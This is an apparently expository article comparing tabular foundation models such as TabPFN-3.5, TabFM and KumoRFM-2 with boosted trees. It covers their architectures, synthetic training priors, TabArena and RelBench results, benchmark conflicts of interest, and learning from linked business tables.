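Predicting whether an open invoice will be paid late can work like a search for similar paid invoices. The last step of classification in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) closely resembles such a search. It weights the training rows by their similarity to the new row and adds up the weighted labels. If three paid invoices had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and only the first two were late, the new invoice would get a 0.9 probability of being late.

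The designs differ in what they turn into a token. The first TabPFN used one token per row, which combines all the columns at the start. TabPFN v2, from 2025, used one token per cell. Its layers alternate between attention within a row, which relates an invoice's amount to its due date, and attention within a column, which relates the amount to all the other amounts. This made the model more accurate, but it also needed more computation. Attention within a column of 1,000 cells has to score a million pairs, and doubling the number of rows quadruples the pairs.

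TabICL, also from 2025, cut the cost by splitting the work into three stages:

- In the column stage, a small fixed set of learned vectors, called inducing points, summarizes each column. Every cell then takes information from the summary instead of from every other cell.
- In the row stage, the cells of each row attend to one another, and a few extra tokens collect the result into a single vector for the row.
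- In the final stage, attention runs between whole rows, and this is where the open invoices draw on the paid ones.

TabPFN-3 works the same way, with 128 inducing points, and Google's TabFM has 256. Kong and colleagues give formulas for the amount of computation in each stage. The table below applies them to a dataset with 50 columns and shows how many billions of pairs one layer has to score.

| Rows | One token per cell, within columns | Column summaries | Within rows | Between whole rows |
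|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 13 | 2.5 | 1,000 |

The counts are only a rough guide to time, because the vectors for whole rows are longer than those for cells (1,024 numbers against 128 in TabFM). Compression lets the model compare whole rows, which takes one-fiftieth as many pairs as comparing cells in each of 50 columns. But the count in the last column still grows with the square of the number of rows, and at a million rows it is far larger than the counts for the other stages. By comparison, the computation for a round of boosting grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows.

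Compressing each row into one vector also loses information. Prior Labs acknowledges that this can become a bottleneck for tables with both many rows and many columns.

The newest designs still compress rows but change the steps before compression. TabICL finishes its column stage before starting its row stage. TabFM alternates between them, with three column blocks, three row blocks, and then three more of each, so information that a cell picks up from its row can feed into the next summary of its column. Neuralk-AI says that both Kumo-Tabular, which NVIDIA (2026) announced in September, and TabPFN-3.5 interleave the blocks in the same way. But Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the model as keeping TabPFN-3's overall design, with new cell encodings and a network twice as wide.

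Several of these models group each column with two neighbours before the first layer, so column order can affect the prediction a little, even though it shouldn't. TabPFN-3.5 averages its predictions over eight shuffled versions of the table.

### Tables longer than those in training

The computation needed for training also grows with the square of the row count, so developers mostly train on short tables. Kong and colleagues first trained TabFM on tables of 2,048 rows, then doubled the length three times, up to 16,384, halving the number of tables per step each time. A company's table of a million past invoices is far longer than any of these.

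Attention itself gets worse at this length. Suppose one paid invoice is highly relevant and scores 10 points higher than each of the others. Weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so this invoice counts about 22,000 times as much as any other. It gets 96% of the total weight among 1,000 others but only about 2% among a million, where its useful information is mostly lost in the average.

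*TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a version of attention that works better on large tables without the model having to be trained on very long ones. Prior Labs, which adopted it for TabPFN-3, explains that it rescales the scores according to the length of the input. If rescaling widened the gap from 10 points to 20 for the longer table, the relevant invoice would again get more than 99% of the weight.

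### What caching saves

When a customer places a new order, the network doesn't have to process all the past invoices again. It uses information from paid invoices to process open ones, but not the reverse. Everything it computes for the paid invoices is therefore the same whatever the new order looks like, so the company can store those results and reuse them.

With 50,000 paid invoices, the first pass scores 2.5 billion pairs in each layer of the final stage. After that, each new invoice requires scoring only 50,000 pairs per layer. Prior Labs found that predicting from a cache was between ten and a thousand times faster than starting over.

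Compressing the rows also makes the stored data much smaller. TabPFN-2.5 had to store data for every cell, while TabPFN-3 stores mostly one set of numbers per row. Prior Labs shrank that set by another factor of eight by using a simpler form of attention for new rows.

Caching doesn't speed up the first pass, though, and a payment record changes often. The model applies attention across the paid invoices, so adding one changes the stored numbers for the rest. The company can either rebuild the cache or predict from slightly outdated records.

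### Where should the training tables come from?

The prior determines what a network can learn. Early priors underrepresented the sudden jumps found in real tables, which trees handle easily, because many random causal models use smooth functions.

In *MITRA*, Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025) fill the gap with tree ensembles. They fit trees to random data, then use the fitted trees to compute targets for new rows of random numbers. They can also skip the fitting and pick the columns and cut points at random. Either way, the targets change in steps. A network trained to predict the targets in many such tables learns to expect thresholds, just as it learned to output 17/18.

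The Amazon team trained separate networks on tables from one source at a time to see what each source contributes. On tables made by extra trees, a kind of forest with partly random cuts, a network trained only on tables from causal models had an AUC of 0.751, while one trained on extra-trees tables had 0.871. The gap was much smaller on causal-model tables, where the extra-trees network scored 0.805 and the causal-model network 0.830. On real tables, the causal-model network scored higher, with 0.857 against 0.847. Mixing the two sources gave 0.866, and adding tables made by gradient boosting gave 0.870.

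The gains are modest, and adding every other kind of tree to the mix did not raise accuracy further. But they suggest that a model can learn step functions from artificial data, and that data generated by causal models alone was not enough for it to learn them fully.

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Shaping the Prior*, keeping the network and the training budget fixed and changing only the program that generates the tables. The table below shows the average AUC on 21 classification tasks from TabArena.

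| Source of the training tables | AUC |
|---|---|
| First TabPFN's generator | 0.576 |
| TabICL's generator, which adds XGBoost functions | 0.636 |
| TabICLv2's generator | 0.791 |
| Five kinds of mechanism, one per table | 0.788 |
| Five kinds of mechanism, mixed within a table | 0.834 |
| One per table, plus heavy tails, missing cells and other defects | 0.832 |

Adding trees helped somewhat, but a wider variety of mechanisms helped much more. In the best version, a single table might combine a tree-like rule for some columns with smooth curves for others. Bouadi and colleagues, who work at Lexsi Labs, designed the winning generator. The scores are so low because their networks were tiny and trained on only 40,000 tables. The ranking might change at full scale.

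Training on more tables from the same generator eventually stops helping. Zhang and colleagues found that the original Mitra improved little after about 37 million tables, or when the network was made deeper than 12 layers. *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor that also has 12 layers but uses different artificial tables and a different optimizer. This successor performs about as well as TabFM on TabArena, so the earlier plateau was probably due to the original generator and training method.

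Some developers train their models on real tables. According to Neuralk-AI, TabDPT learns from a collection of real tables with self-supervised objectives, meaning that the training targets come from the tables themselves. For instance, the model can learn to predict a hidden column from the rest. Real-TabPFN starts with TabPFN v2, which was trained on artificial tables, and continues training it on selected real ones.

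Real tables can include patterns that no one thought to put in a generator, but there are far fewer real tables than generated ones. *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that a network can learn to generalize from a single real table if developers keep changing which column it predicts and which columns it uses as inputs. A table with 20 columns allows about ten million such combinations, though they are much less varied than ten million separate tables because they all come from the same rows.

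Training on real tables also creates a problem for benchmarks, because the same tables might appear in the test. Artificial tables avoid this, and companies don't have to hand over customer records. TabFM, TabPFN-3 and the open Seldon models all train only on artificial tables.

Developers have instead been making artificial tables more like real ones. Neuralk-AI removes cells from half of its training tables, and sometimes a cell's value affects whether it is removed. Prior Labs added changes over time and relationships between locations to TabPFN-3's prior. That prior also includes tasks where the network must predict beyond the range of the training data. Trees are poor at this because each leaf predicts an average of outcomes in the training data. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs added more columns with many categories, and tables where the test rows belong to a different group from the training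 rows.

### Have the networks learned the trees' old tricks?

Trees had three advantages over the neural networks of 2022: they could fit irregular targets, ignored useless columns, and treated each column as meaningful in itself. Pretraining could in principle give a network all three. For example, a network pretrained on millions of tables where single columns matter no longer treats every direction in the data alike, so Ng's theorem doesn't apply to it.

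TabPFN-3.5 also gives its network each value's rank among the training rows' values in the same column. Trees use only this order. Invoices of $100, $200, $300 and $1 million get evenly spaced ranks, and replacing the amounts with their logarithms would not change the ranks. The network still receives the amounts, because their size can matter.

The first TabPFN had trouble with useless columns, possibly in part because it combined all the columns of a row into one token before applying attention. To see how newer models perform, Neuralk-AI built a set of tests called Breaking TFMs and published the results in November 2026. Each of its ten probes starts with an easy artificial table and makes one thing about it harder. Because Neuralk-AI chose the formulas behind the tables, it can calculate the accuracy of a perfect predictor that knows them. A model's loss on a probe is how much its accuracy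 falls from the easy table to the hardest, as a percentage of the perfect predictor's accuracy.

Neuralk-AI tested ten foundation models, including two of its own, Seldon and Seldon-Mini. The hardest versions of five probes gave these results:

| What makes the table hard | Perfect accuracy | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 useless columns beside 5 useful ones | 76.7% | 0.3% (EXAONE-Tabular) | 4.3% (Seldon) |
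| A target that oscillates 50 times | 94.5% | 2.9% (Seldon) | 47.0% (TabICLv2) |
| Parity of eight bits | 95.4% | 0% (three models) | 46.7% (EXAONE-Tabular) |
| A category column with 1,000 values | 81.0% | 7.5% (Seldon-Mini) | 12.7% (Xiaomi-TabLDM) |
| 200 classes | 76.2% | 11.4% (Kumo-Tabular-Medium) | 18.9% (TabICLv2) |

Useless columns no longer seem to be much of a problem. Even the worst model lost only a few points of accuracy when useless columns outnumbered useful ones by a hundred to one. All ten models lost less than 1% on the other five probes, which include shuffling category codes and adding a million to every value.

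The oscillating target is an extreme version of the month-end spike in late payments. The right answer switches between two classes about 100 times along one column, with around 16 training rows for each band. TabICLv2 got 50.0% right, no better than chance, while Seldon got 91.7%. Seldon and TabFM both pass each value through learned sine and cosine waves before the first layer, which makes small differences between values easier to detect. That probably helps, but the prior matters too. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-2.5 predicted fast oscillations poorly, and addressed this in TabPFN-3 by improving the oscillating functions in its artificial tables. Foundation models can therefore learn irregular targets, though not all of them have.

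In the parity probe, the label depends on whether an odd number of eight yes-or-no columns are yes, with 5% of the labels flipped. The columns have only 256 possible combinations, and there are about 1,600 training rows, so a simple lookup table would do well. Seldon, Seldon-Mini and Xiaomi-TabLDM matched the perfect predictor, and TabFM came close with 93.8%. Kumo-Tabular scored 67.4%, and the rest did worse.

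Trees have no established advantage on parity. When the label is the parity of eight binary columns, any seven of them reveal nothing about it without the eighth, so an algorithm that picks one cut at a time has nothing to guide it. XGBoost's default trees make at most six cuts on the way to a leaf, and no sum of such trees can represent the parity of eight bits.

The category probe is the closest to company data, which has thousands of customer and product codes. All ten models lost accuracy on it. Some of that loss is unavoidable. With 1,000 values and about 1,600 training rows, a model has to estimate the effect of each value from one or two examples, whereas the perfect predictor uses the true effects. The same is true of the 200 classes, which have about eight training rows each.

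Running a well-tuned CatBoost on the same tables would show how much of the loss is due to the models, but Neuralk-AI did not run any trees on the probes. It also left out the TabPFN family, so the probes don't directly measure progress since 2022 in handling useless columns. Neuralk-AI designed both the probes and Seldon-Mini, the model that came first overall. Every table has 2,000 rows and follows a neat formula, which makes it more like the artificial tables these networks train on than like a bank's invoices.

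## The case that foundation models have already overtaken trees

In September 2026 Prior Labs, which develops the TabPFN models, wrote that foundation models had replaced boosted trees as "the strongest predictors on standard i.i.d. benchmarks". In practice, i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) means that the benchmarks split their data randomly into training and test sets. Google Research, NVIDIA, Amazon and several academic groups have released models that support the claim. The claim is right for this narrow class of benchmarks, and most of the evidence for it comes from TabArena.

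### TabArena in 2025

Erickson and colleagues gathered 1,053 candidate datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked the tables by hand. They removed duplicates, tables generated from formulas, tables with fewer than 500 training rows, and data that wasn't really tabular, including at least 16 sets of handwritten digits or letters. Few of the tables used in the older debate met the criteria. Only 12 of those in the 2022 benchmark that defenders of trees rely on did, and only one of the 11 that Shwartz-Ziv and Armon had used.

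About half of the 51 remaining tables have fewer than 6,500 rows, and the largest has 150,000. Each model trains on a random two thirds of a table, which is at most 100,000 rows, and predicts the rest. It does this 30 times on the smallest tables and nine times on the others, with a new random split each time.

The first results, from 2025, were good for trees. Tuned and ensembled LightGBM had an Elo rating of 1532, just behind the ordinary networks RealMLP (1569) and TabM (1552). The best foundation model, TabPFN v2, had only 1414, but that rating understates its performance because it could take at most 10,000 training rows. Erickson and colleagues therefore ran it on 33 tables and gave it the score of a default random forest on the other 18. TabPFN v2 beat everything else by a large margin on the 33 tables.

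Foundation models also came first on 29 tables in that first round, and boosted trees on seven. The foundation models were already the best choice on many small tables but were unusable on most of the larger ones. LightGBM and CatBoost were seldom the best, but they worked on every table. The differences among the top models were not statistically significant, and the leading group always included at least one kind of boosted tree.

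### Two years of new models

TabPFN v2 appeared in *Nature* in January 2025. Later models first removed the size limit and then became more accurate. Elo ratings depend on which other models are on the leaderboard, so ratings from different months aren't strictly comparable. The table below therefore also gives each model's lead over tuned and ensembled LightGBM on the same leaderboard. The first row comes from Erickson and colleagues, and the others come from Prior Labs' reports of May and September 2026.

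| Model | Released | Board | Elo | Lead over LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2, tuned and ensembled | January 2025 | 2025 | 1414 | −118 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | May 2026 | 1526 | +88 |
| TabICLv2 | early 2026 | May 2026 | 1599 | +161 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | May 2026 | 1677 | +239 |
| TabFM | June 2026 | September 2026 | 1780 | +376 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | September 2026 | 1866 | +462 |

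Trees lost their lead on the full TabArena benchmark with TabPFN-2.5, which could handle up to 100,000 rows and 2,000 columns, enough for every table in the benchmark. Six months later, Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3 won 80% of its comparisons with tuned and ensembled CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost, and that a paid "Thinking" mode won over 93%. This mode spends more computation on each table, but the company keeps the method secret.

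The comparison favors the trees in one respect, because they are tuned and ensembled while every foundation model below the first row of the table runs with default settings. TabPFN-3.5 also rates 129 points above the "extreme" setting of AutoGluon, a program that spends up to four hours per dataset tuning and combining many kinds of model.

Boosted trees now almost never come first. By Prior Labs' count in September, they were the best method on about 0.1 of 51 tables. (The count is fractional because a model can win on some splits of a table and lose on others.) Trees win so rarely partly because they have more rivals now, and a tree model that beats nine foundation models but loses to one other gets no credit. Not every foundation model beats the trees, however. TabSwift, one of the weaker ones, rates 1333, slightly below tuned and ensembled XGBoost at 1352.

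### Who is in first place?

Several developers have claimed first place since the summer, and their claims are compatible because they cover different comparisons. In September, Prior Labs ranked the Thinking mode of TabPFN-3.5 first among 89 methods. The same month, Kong and colleagues ranked Google's TabFM first among foundation models with default settings, in a comparison that did not include TabPFN-3.5. They ranked TabFM-Auto, which uses a language model to write new columns for each table, first overall.

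Both rankings are out of date. Neuralk-AI reports that the official leaderboard had 109 entries from 59 models on 16 November 2026. LimiX-2-1016, an update of a model released in September, scored 1998, NVIDIA's Kumo-Tabular scored 1971, and Neuralk-AI's own Seldon was fourth with 1904. The uncertainty ranges of the top four overlap, so their order could easily change with a different set of tables. Amazon's Mitra-v2 performs about as well as TabFM.

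The ranking of foundation models also depends on who runs the test. Seldon won 54% of its comparisons with Kumo-Tabular on TabBench, a private benchmark that Neuralk-AI built and runs, but at most 38% on each of two public benchmarks. A company choosing between foundation models should treat a developer's own benchmark with some suspicion.

Which foundation model ranks first hardly matters to the comparison with trees, though. Many of these models rate well above the best trees, and separate teams trained them on different artificial tables, so one laboratory's mistake or lucky result couldn't explain the lead.

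### How large are the wins?

A company cares more about the size of its errors than about Elo. TabArena has a measure for this called improvability, which compares a model's error $e$ on a table with that of the best model on the board:

$$\text{improvability} = \frac{e - e_{\text{best}}}{e}$$

For yes-or-no targets, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If a model's AUC is 0.80 and the best AUC is 0.82, the errors are 0.20 and 0.18, and the improvability is 10%.

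In September the average improvability was 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5 and 16.4% for tuned and ensembled LightGBM. This means the best possible choice would have had 93.0% of TabPFN-3.5's error and 83.6% of LightGBM's, so TabPFN-3.5's error was about 10% lower than LightGBM's (83.6 / 93.0 ≈ 0.90). The result is approximate because this division is exact only for a single table, and these figures are averages.

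The next table repeats the calculation for different parts of TabArena, using Prior Labs' ratings. In each row, "trees" refers to the tuned and ensembled boosted-tree model with the highest Elo.

| Tables | Trees' Elo | TabPFN-3.5's Elo | Elo lead | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 1404 | 1866 | 462 | about 10% |
| 36 with up to 10,000 training rows | 1372 | 1796 | 424 | about 10% |
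| 15 with more than 10,000 | 1600 | 2293 | 693 | about 9% |
| 38 classification | 1411 | 1845 | 434 | about 11% |
| 13 regression | 1479 | 2103 | 624 | about 8% |

The two largest Elo leads occur alongside the two smallest reductions in error. TabPFN-3.5 would be expected to beat the trees in 98% of comparisons on the larger tables and 92% on the smaller ones, but it reduces error slightly less on the larger tables.

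Elo behaves this way because it depends on how consistently one model beats the other. Both models predict the same test rows, so an unusually hard set of rows lowers both scores, and the difference between the scores varies much less than the scores themselves. Suppose a foundation model has an average AUC of 0.802 and the trees have 0.800, and the difference typically varies by 0.0013 from one split to the next. The foundation model then wins about 94% of the splits, which corresponds to a lead of about 470 Elo points. If the average difference and its variation were both ten times as large, the Elo lead would be the same. Larger tables have larger test sets, which makes the difference steadier and probably explains much of the 693-point lead.

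A lender whose trees have an AUC of 0.80 puts 20 out of every 100 pairs of good and bad borrowers in the wrong order, and a foundation model that reduced the error by 10% would bring that down to 18. For a numerical target, an 8% reduction would turn a typical error of 10 days into 9.2. By the same calculation, tuning and ensembling LightGBM reduces its error by about 5% compared with the default version. Switching from the tuned and ensembled version to TabPFN-3.5 gives a further reduction about twice as large.

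These estimates are rougher for classification than for regression, judging by the geometric mean errors that Kong and colleagues also publish. On regression tables, TabFM's geometric mean error is 4.0% lower than tuned RealMLP's, and the method used above also gives 4.0%. On classification tables, TabFM's error is 18% lower, but the method gives 12%.

Part of the trouble is that models already score almost perfectly on some tables. Prior Labs names two, one on detecting contaminants in hazelnut spread and one on bankruptcies among Polish companies, where AUC exceeds 0.997. If one model has an AUC of 0.997 and another has 0.9985, the second has half the error, although the AUCs differ by only 0.0015. An improvability of 50% on one table adds about one percentage point to the average over 51 tables. These two tables are the main reason TabFM has a lower average improvability than TabPFN-3.5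 (6.1% against 7.0%) despite its lower Elo. Prior Labs has an interest in pointing this out, but the arithmetic is correct and applies equally to comparisons that favour Prior Labs.

### Loans, bankruptcies and lost customers

Several TabArena tables describe problems that banks and shops actually have:

| Table | Rows | What to predict |
|---|---|---|
| credit-g | 1,000 | whether a loan applicant is a good risk |
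| Polish companies | 5,910 | bankruptcy |
| Bank Customer Churn | 10,000 | whether a customer leaves |
| Online shoppers | 12,330 | whether a visit ends in a purchase |
| Credit card clients | 30,000 | default on the next payment |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | 150,000 | serious trouble repaying debts |

Foundation models do well on tables like these. Neuralk-AI reports that Seldon was in the top three on six of TabArena's eight finance tables and first on two, credit-g and Bank Customer Churn. But a model can rank first by a small margin. Each split of credit-g has only about 333 test applicants, so luck can noticeably affect the AUC, and all 30 splits in the average draw on the same 1,000 people. On the Polish table, no rival can beat a model with an AUC of 0.997 by more than 0.003.

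Neuralk-AI's private benchmark contains more business problems, including a set of 54 industrial uses such as credit, commerce and marketing. LimiX-2 came first of 15 on that set, and CatBoost, the only single tree model in the comparison, finished outside the top ten. But Neuralk-AI had left out tables where boosted trees were already close to the maximum score. That is reasonable if the aim is to tell good models apart, but it makes switching look more valuable than it would be across all of a company's problems, which include some like those left out.

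None of these results includes the columns that a bank's own analysts would build by hand. Erickson and colleagues tested every model on the columns that came with the table and warned that such feature engineering could change the ranking. IBM's late-payment system relied on hand-built columns. Better columns could help foundation models as much as trees, or more, but TabArena's main comparison cannot show whether they would.

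### Can TabArena be trusted?

The people who run TabArena are not neutral. When it opened, Erickson and colleagues disclosed that two of them had helped create TabPFN v2, that one of those two was affiliated with Prior Labs, and that another had co-written TabICL. Five of TabArena's seven authors now appear in Prior Labs' list of contributors to TabPFN-3.5.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the code, the splits and the trees' predictions are public, and anyone who suspects that the trees were set up badly can rerun them. The maintainers' rivals have also reached the top of the leaderboard. In November, LimiX-2-1016, Kumo-Tabular and Seldon all rated above TabPFN-3.5 on the classification tables.

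A more serious worry is that developers have been able to aim at the same 51 tables for over a year. Training only on artificial data keeps the test rows out of the training set, but it doesn't stop a developer from trying many ways of generating that data and releasing the model that scores best. Kong and colleagues say they varied the shape and contents of their artificial tables partly to keep the evaluation tables within the range that TabFM had trained on. This is sensible, but it probably makes the scores a little higher than they would be on new tables. Meanwhile, the trees are still tuned with much the same search over settings as in 2025.

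For the most part, the lead doesn't shrink sharply on other benchmarks, which suggests that this kind of selection doesn't explain most of it. On TALENT, an academic collection of 300 tables that overlaps only partly with TabArena, Prior Labs compared its models with results that other researchers had already published. TabPFN-3.5 won 91% of its comparisons with the best model that was not a foundation model. The company got 98% on STRABLE, a set of 108 tables with text such as names, addresses and notes, though it used its Thinking mode and did not rerun the baselines. Text columns are common in business, so the STRABLE result matters more to companies than another win on numerical tables would.

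In both cases Prior Labs ran its own models. TabBench-Bio, a set of 46 biomedical tables, comes from a group that Neuralk-AI describes as independent, and it is unrelated to Neuralk-AI's TabBench. Foundation models hold the first six places on its leaderboard of 13 November 2026, with Kumo-Tabular first at 1240 and a default random forest at 1000. That gap means Kumo-Tabular would be expected to beat the random forest about 80% of the time, a much smaller lead than on TabArena. The main ranking allows only 100 training rows and up to 10,000 columns per table, which is very different from a bank's payment records, and the tree models that Neuralk-AI shows for comparison use default settings. TabBench-Bio is useful mainly as a check that foundation models' advantage isn't confined to the tables their developers were targeting.

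Christoph Molnar also finds that the newest foundation models usually win, but he still recommends trees for some tables, including yes-or-no tasks with more than about 44,000 rows. TabArena has only six such tables. A strong result on its 15 larger tables doesn't refute him, because most of them have far fewer rows or a different kind of target.

### Modest tables, split at random

Defenders of trees can accept these numbers and still object that TabArena left out the harder cases. Its tables are small compared with those of a large bank or retailer, and all its splits are random.

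TabArena's selection process supports them. After Erickson and colleagues had applied all their other criteria, 119 datasets remained. They kept the 51 for which a random split was appropriate and excluded the 68 that needed a split by time or by group. More than half of the realistic prediction problems they had collected were therefore of a kind that TabArena doesn't test. IBM's late invoices would also have been excluded, because they had to be split by date.

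Erickson and colleagues described TabArena only as a benchmark for small and medium tables with random splits, and left other settings for future work. Prior Labs also acknowledges that on BeyondArena, tuned and ensembled ordinary neural networks still do better than its TabPFN-3.5 on large tables and on test data from later dates or unseen groups.

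## The case that linked tables and transaction histories matter more

Every table in TabArena is flat, meaning that everything a model may use about a loan applicant or a shopper is already in one row. Companies usually keep such information in many tables. Researchers at SAP, payment firms such as Visa, and developers of models for linked tables argue that much of the value of company data lies in the links between tables, the meaning of names and codes, and the order of events, which flat benchmarks leave out. If they are right, the choice between trees and a foundation model matters less than what information an analyst discards when flattening the data.

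### Turning three tables into one row

Suppose a wholesaler keeps customers, orders and payments in three tables. Each order carries a customer number, and each payment carries an order number. After matching payments to orders, the wholesaler has these records for two customers:

| Customer | Month | Order | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | January | $1,000 | 0 |
| Alder | February | $1,000 | 0 |
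| Alder | March | $9,000 | 20 |
| Alder | April | $9,000 | 20 |
| Birch | January | $9,000 | 0 |
| Birch | February | $1,000 | 20 |
| Birch | March | $9,000 | 0 |
| Birch | April | $1,000 | 20 |

Both customers now order another $9,000 of goods, and the wholesaler wants to know who will pay late. Boosted trees need one row per customer, so an analyst has to summarize the past orders. The obvious summaries are identical for both customers, with four orders, an average size of $5,000, an average lateness of 10 days and 50% of orders paid late. No model can tell Alder from Birch using those columns. But Alder pays its large orders late and Birch pays its small ones late, so Alder is more likely to pay this one late.

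An analyst can solve the problem by adding better columns. The average lateness on orders above $5,000 is 20 days for Alder and zero for Birch, so a tree can separate them with one split. But the analyst has to think of that column first. Five kinds of summary, applied to two columns over four time windows and three ranges of order size, already give 120 candidates.

Computing the columns takes care too. If a customer pays a $9,000 order in three instalments, a careless join of orders to payments counts the order three times. Every training row also needs its own cut-off date, because a column that includes later payments may reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict.

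Robinson, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) measured how much work it takes to build columns from linked tables. Their paper, *RelBench*, introduced a public benchmark of seven databases, including Amazon book reviews and H&M purchases, with 30 prediction tasks, all tested on later dates than the training data. They recruited a data scientist with five years' experience in finance to build columns for 15 of the tasks and feed them to a tuned LightGBM. Each task took an average of 12.3 hours and 878 lines of code.

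### What the other tables are worth

The results on RelBench show that this work improves predictions. The table below gives the average AUCs that *KumoRFM-2*, a paper from Kumo (Hudovernik, López and colleagues, 2026), reports on 12 yes-or-no tasks.

| Predictor | Columns from one table | Hand-built columns from all tables |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.637 | 0.756 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.616 | 0.749 |

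Using the other tables raises the AUC by 0.12 or 0.13, while switching between the two predictors changes it by about 0.02 at most. Newer foundation models would probably do better than TabPFN-2.5, but they would still be limited by the information in a single table. H&M's customer table, for instance, holds only simple biographical details, which are of little use for predicting whether someone will stop buying.

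This supports the view that links between tables matter more than the choice of predictor. But it isn't evidence against trees, because LightGBM used the extra columns well and performed slightly better.

### Reading linked rows directly

Robinson and colleagues also tested GraphSAGE, a neural network that needs no summary columns. It treats the database as a graph in which each row is a node and each key that links two rows is an edge. The network turns every row into a list of numbers, then updates each list using the rows linked to it. In the wholesaler's database, the first update combines each order's size with the lateness of its payment, and the second combines the orders into a description of the customer. Because the network combines size and lateness before it adds the orders up, it can learn that Alder pays large orders late.

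GraphSAGE matched or beat the data scientist on 11 of the 15 tasks, with about half an hour of human work and 56 new lines of code per task. The saving in labour is impressive, even though the line count leaves out code that the team could reuse, but the gain in accuracy is much less impressive. In Kumo's table of results, GraphSAGE has an average AUC of 0.758 on the 12 yes-or-no tasks, compared with 0.756 for LightGBM with hand-built columns. On the nine numerical tasks, LightGBM's average error was about 4% lower than GraphSAGE's.

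The data scientist also had at most four hours to explore the data and one hour to think of columns, and then had to follow fixed steps. Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, point out that practitioners normally improve their columns after seeing how well they work. A company's trees could therefore be better than the ones in this study.

GraphSAGE still needs training for each task. Relational foundation models apply in-context learning to linked tables, so a company can skip that training too. One design, the relational transformer, turns each cell into a token that combines its value with its column and table names. Each layer applies attention among cells in the same column, then among cells in the same row, then between rows linked by keys. To predict Alder's next payment, the model would follow links from the new order and collect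 several thousand cells, including cells from older orders with known outcomes.

KumoRFM-2 first condenses each row within its own table, using the known outcomes to favour relevant columns. It then applies attention across links and between examples. This takes less computation than comparing every cell with every other cell.

Hudovernik and colleagues built an artificial database to show what fixed summaries can lose. As with Alder and Birch, the correct prediction depends on whether two features occur together in the same linked row. Any model given only column-by-column summaries scores an AUC of 0.5, while KumoRFM-2 reaches 1.0. The example proves that flattening can destroy all the useful information, but not that this happens often in real databases.

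### KumoRFM-2 against hand-built columns

On the 12 yes-or-no tasks in RelBench, KumoRFM-2 has an average AUC of 0.796, compared with 0.756 for LightGBM with hand-built columns. It used at most 10,000 labelled examples per task and no task-specific training. Splitting the tasks by database shows where the lead comes from:

| Tasks | Training examples per task | LightGBM, hand-built columns | KumoRFM-2 | Lead |
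|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 on Formula 1 racing | 1,400 to 11,400 | 0.761 | 0.884 | 0.123 |
| 5 on advertising, social events and clinical trials | 3,800 to 87,000 | 0.721 | 0.763 | 0.042 |
| 5 on Amazon, H&M and Stack Exchange | 1.4 to 4.7 million | 0.790 | 0.794 | 0.004 |

The racing result is not a fair comparison. RelBench normally freezes the database at a single test date, and most methods follow that rule. Hayler and colleagues found that KumoRFM-2 could also use races held between that date and each prediction, sometimes several extra years of results. Removing this information lowers a model's AUC by more than 0.10 on the two racing tasks. When those tasks are excluded, KumoRFM-2's average lead over the trees falls from 0.040 to 0.023.

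The lead on the middle group is more convincing, and it matters to companies with few past outcomes to learn from. The lead almost disappears on the largest databases, which include the tasks about customers who stop buying. Hudovernik and colleagues expect larger contexts to help there, because KumoRFM-2 was given less than 1% of the available examples.

For numerical targets, KumoRFM-2's average error was about 6% lower than that of the hand-built trees, or 4% lower without the racing task. The trees were more accurate on three of the nine tasks, with about 12% lower error on the one about the future value of Amazon products. Hudovernik and colleagues suggest that an expert's summaries sometimes capture slow, broad trends better than a model that starts from individual transactions.

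Hayler and colleagues also could find no explanation of how Kumo chose its settings for each task. The released configurations differ from task to task along five dimensions, which allow 384 combinations.

Kumo reports a clearer win on SALT, a set of four linked sales tables from SAP that *RelBench v2* (2026) has since added. Each of the eight tasks is to fill in a missing field of a sales order, such as the payment terms. The measure is mean reciprocal rank, which gives a model 1 point for ranking the right answer first, 1/2 for second, and so on. KumoRFM-2 averaged 0.83, and fine-tuning raised this to 0.89. XGBoost had scored 0.76 in SAP's original tests.

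But those were weak tests of trees. Klein and colleagues joined the four tables, filled in missing values and ran each model without tuning. They used the dates only to split the data and then dropped them. LightGBM scored 0.50, slightly worse than always guessing the most common answers, which suggests a poor setup rather than a limit of boosting. GraphSAGE, which used the linked tables directly, scored only 0.67, well below XGBoost.

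A better test of the links varies only how much the model can use them. Hudovernik and colleagues did this on some of the SALT tasks by changing how many links away from the order line KumoRFM-2 could look. With no links, it matched TabICLv2, an ordinary tabular foundation model. Its performance improved sharply with the first link and stopped improving after about four. The linked rows therefore held useful information that the model could not get from the order line alone.

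### Does flattening have to lose?

In August 2026, Prior Labs released RelArena-α, which reruns many competing methods under common rules on 21 RelBench tasks. The two leading entries use opposite approaches.

TabPFN-Rel, from Prior Labs, flattens the database automatically. It follows every chain of keys up to a chosen length, computes summaries such as counts and averages, and gives the resulting columns to TabPFN-3. RT-PluRel is a relational transformer that reads linked cells directly. Its developers trained it on artificial databases and, for RelArena-α, also fine-tuned it on each task.

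RT-PluRel came first overall in August, while TabPFN-Rel came first among the methods that used the benchmark's standard tuning procedure. In September, Prior Labs replaced TabPFN-3 with the stronger TabPFN-3.5-Plus, and TabPFN-Rel took the overall lead. It won 57% of its comparisons with RT-PluRel, or about 12 of 21 tasks, which is close to a draw.

Prior Labs runs the benchmark and competes in it, a conflict of interest that Hayler and colleagues disclose. But a developer of the relational transformer contributed the RT-PluRel entry. One difference in the rules may even favour RT-PluRel, which can use records dated at the exact moment of the prediction, while TabPFN-Rel cannot.

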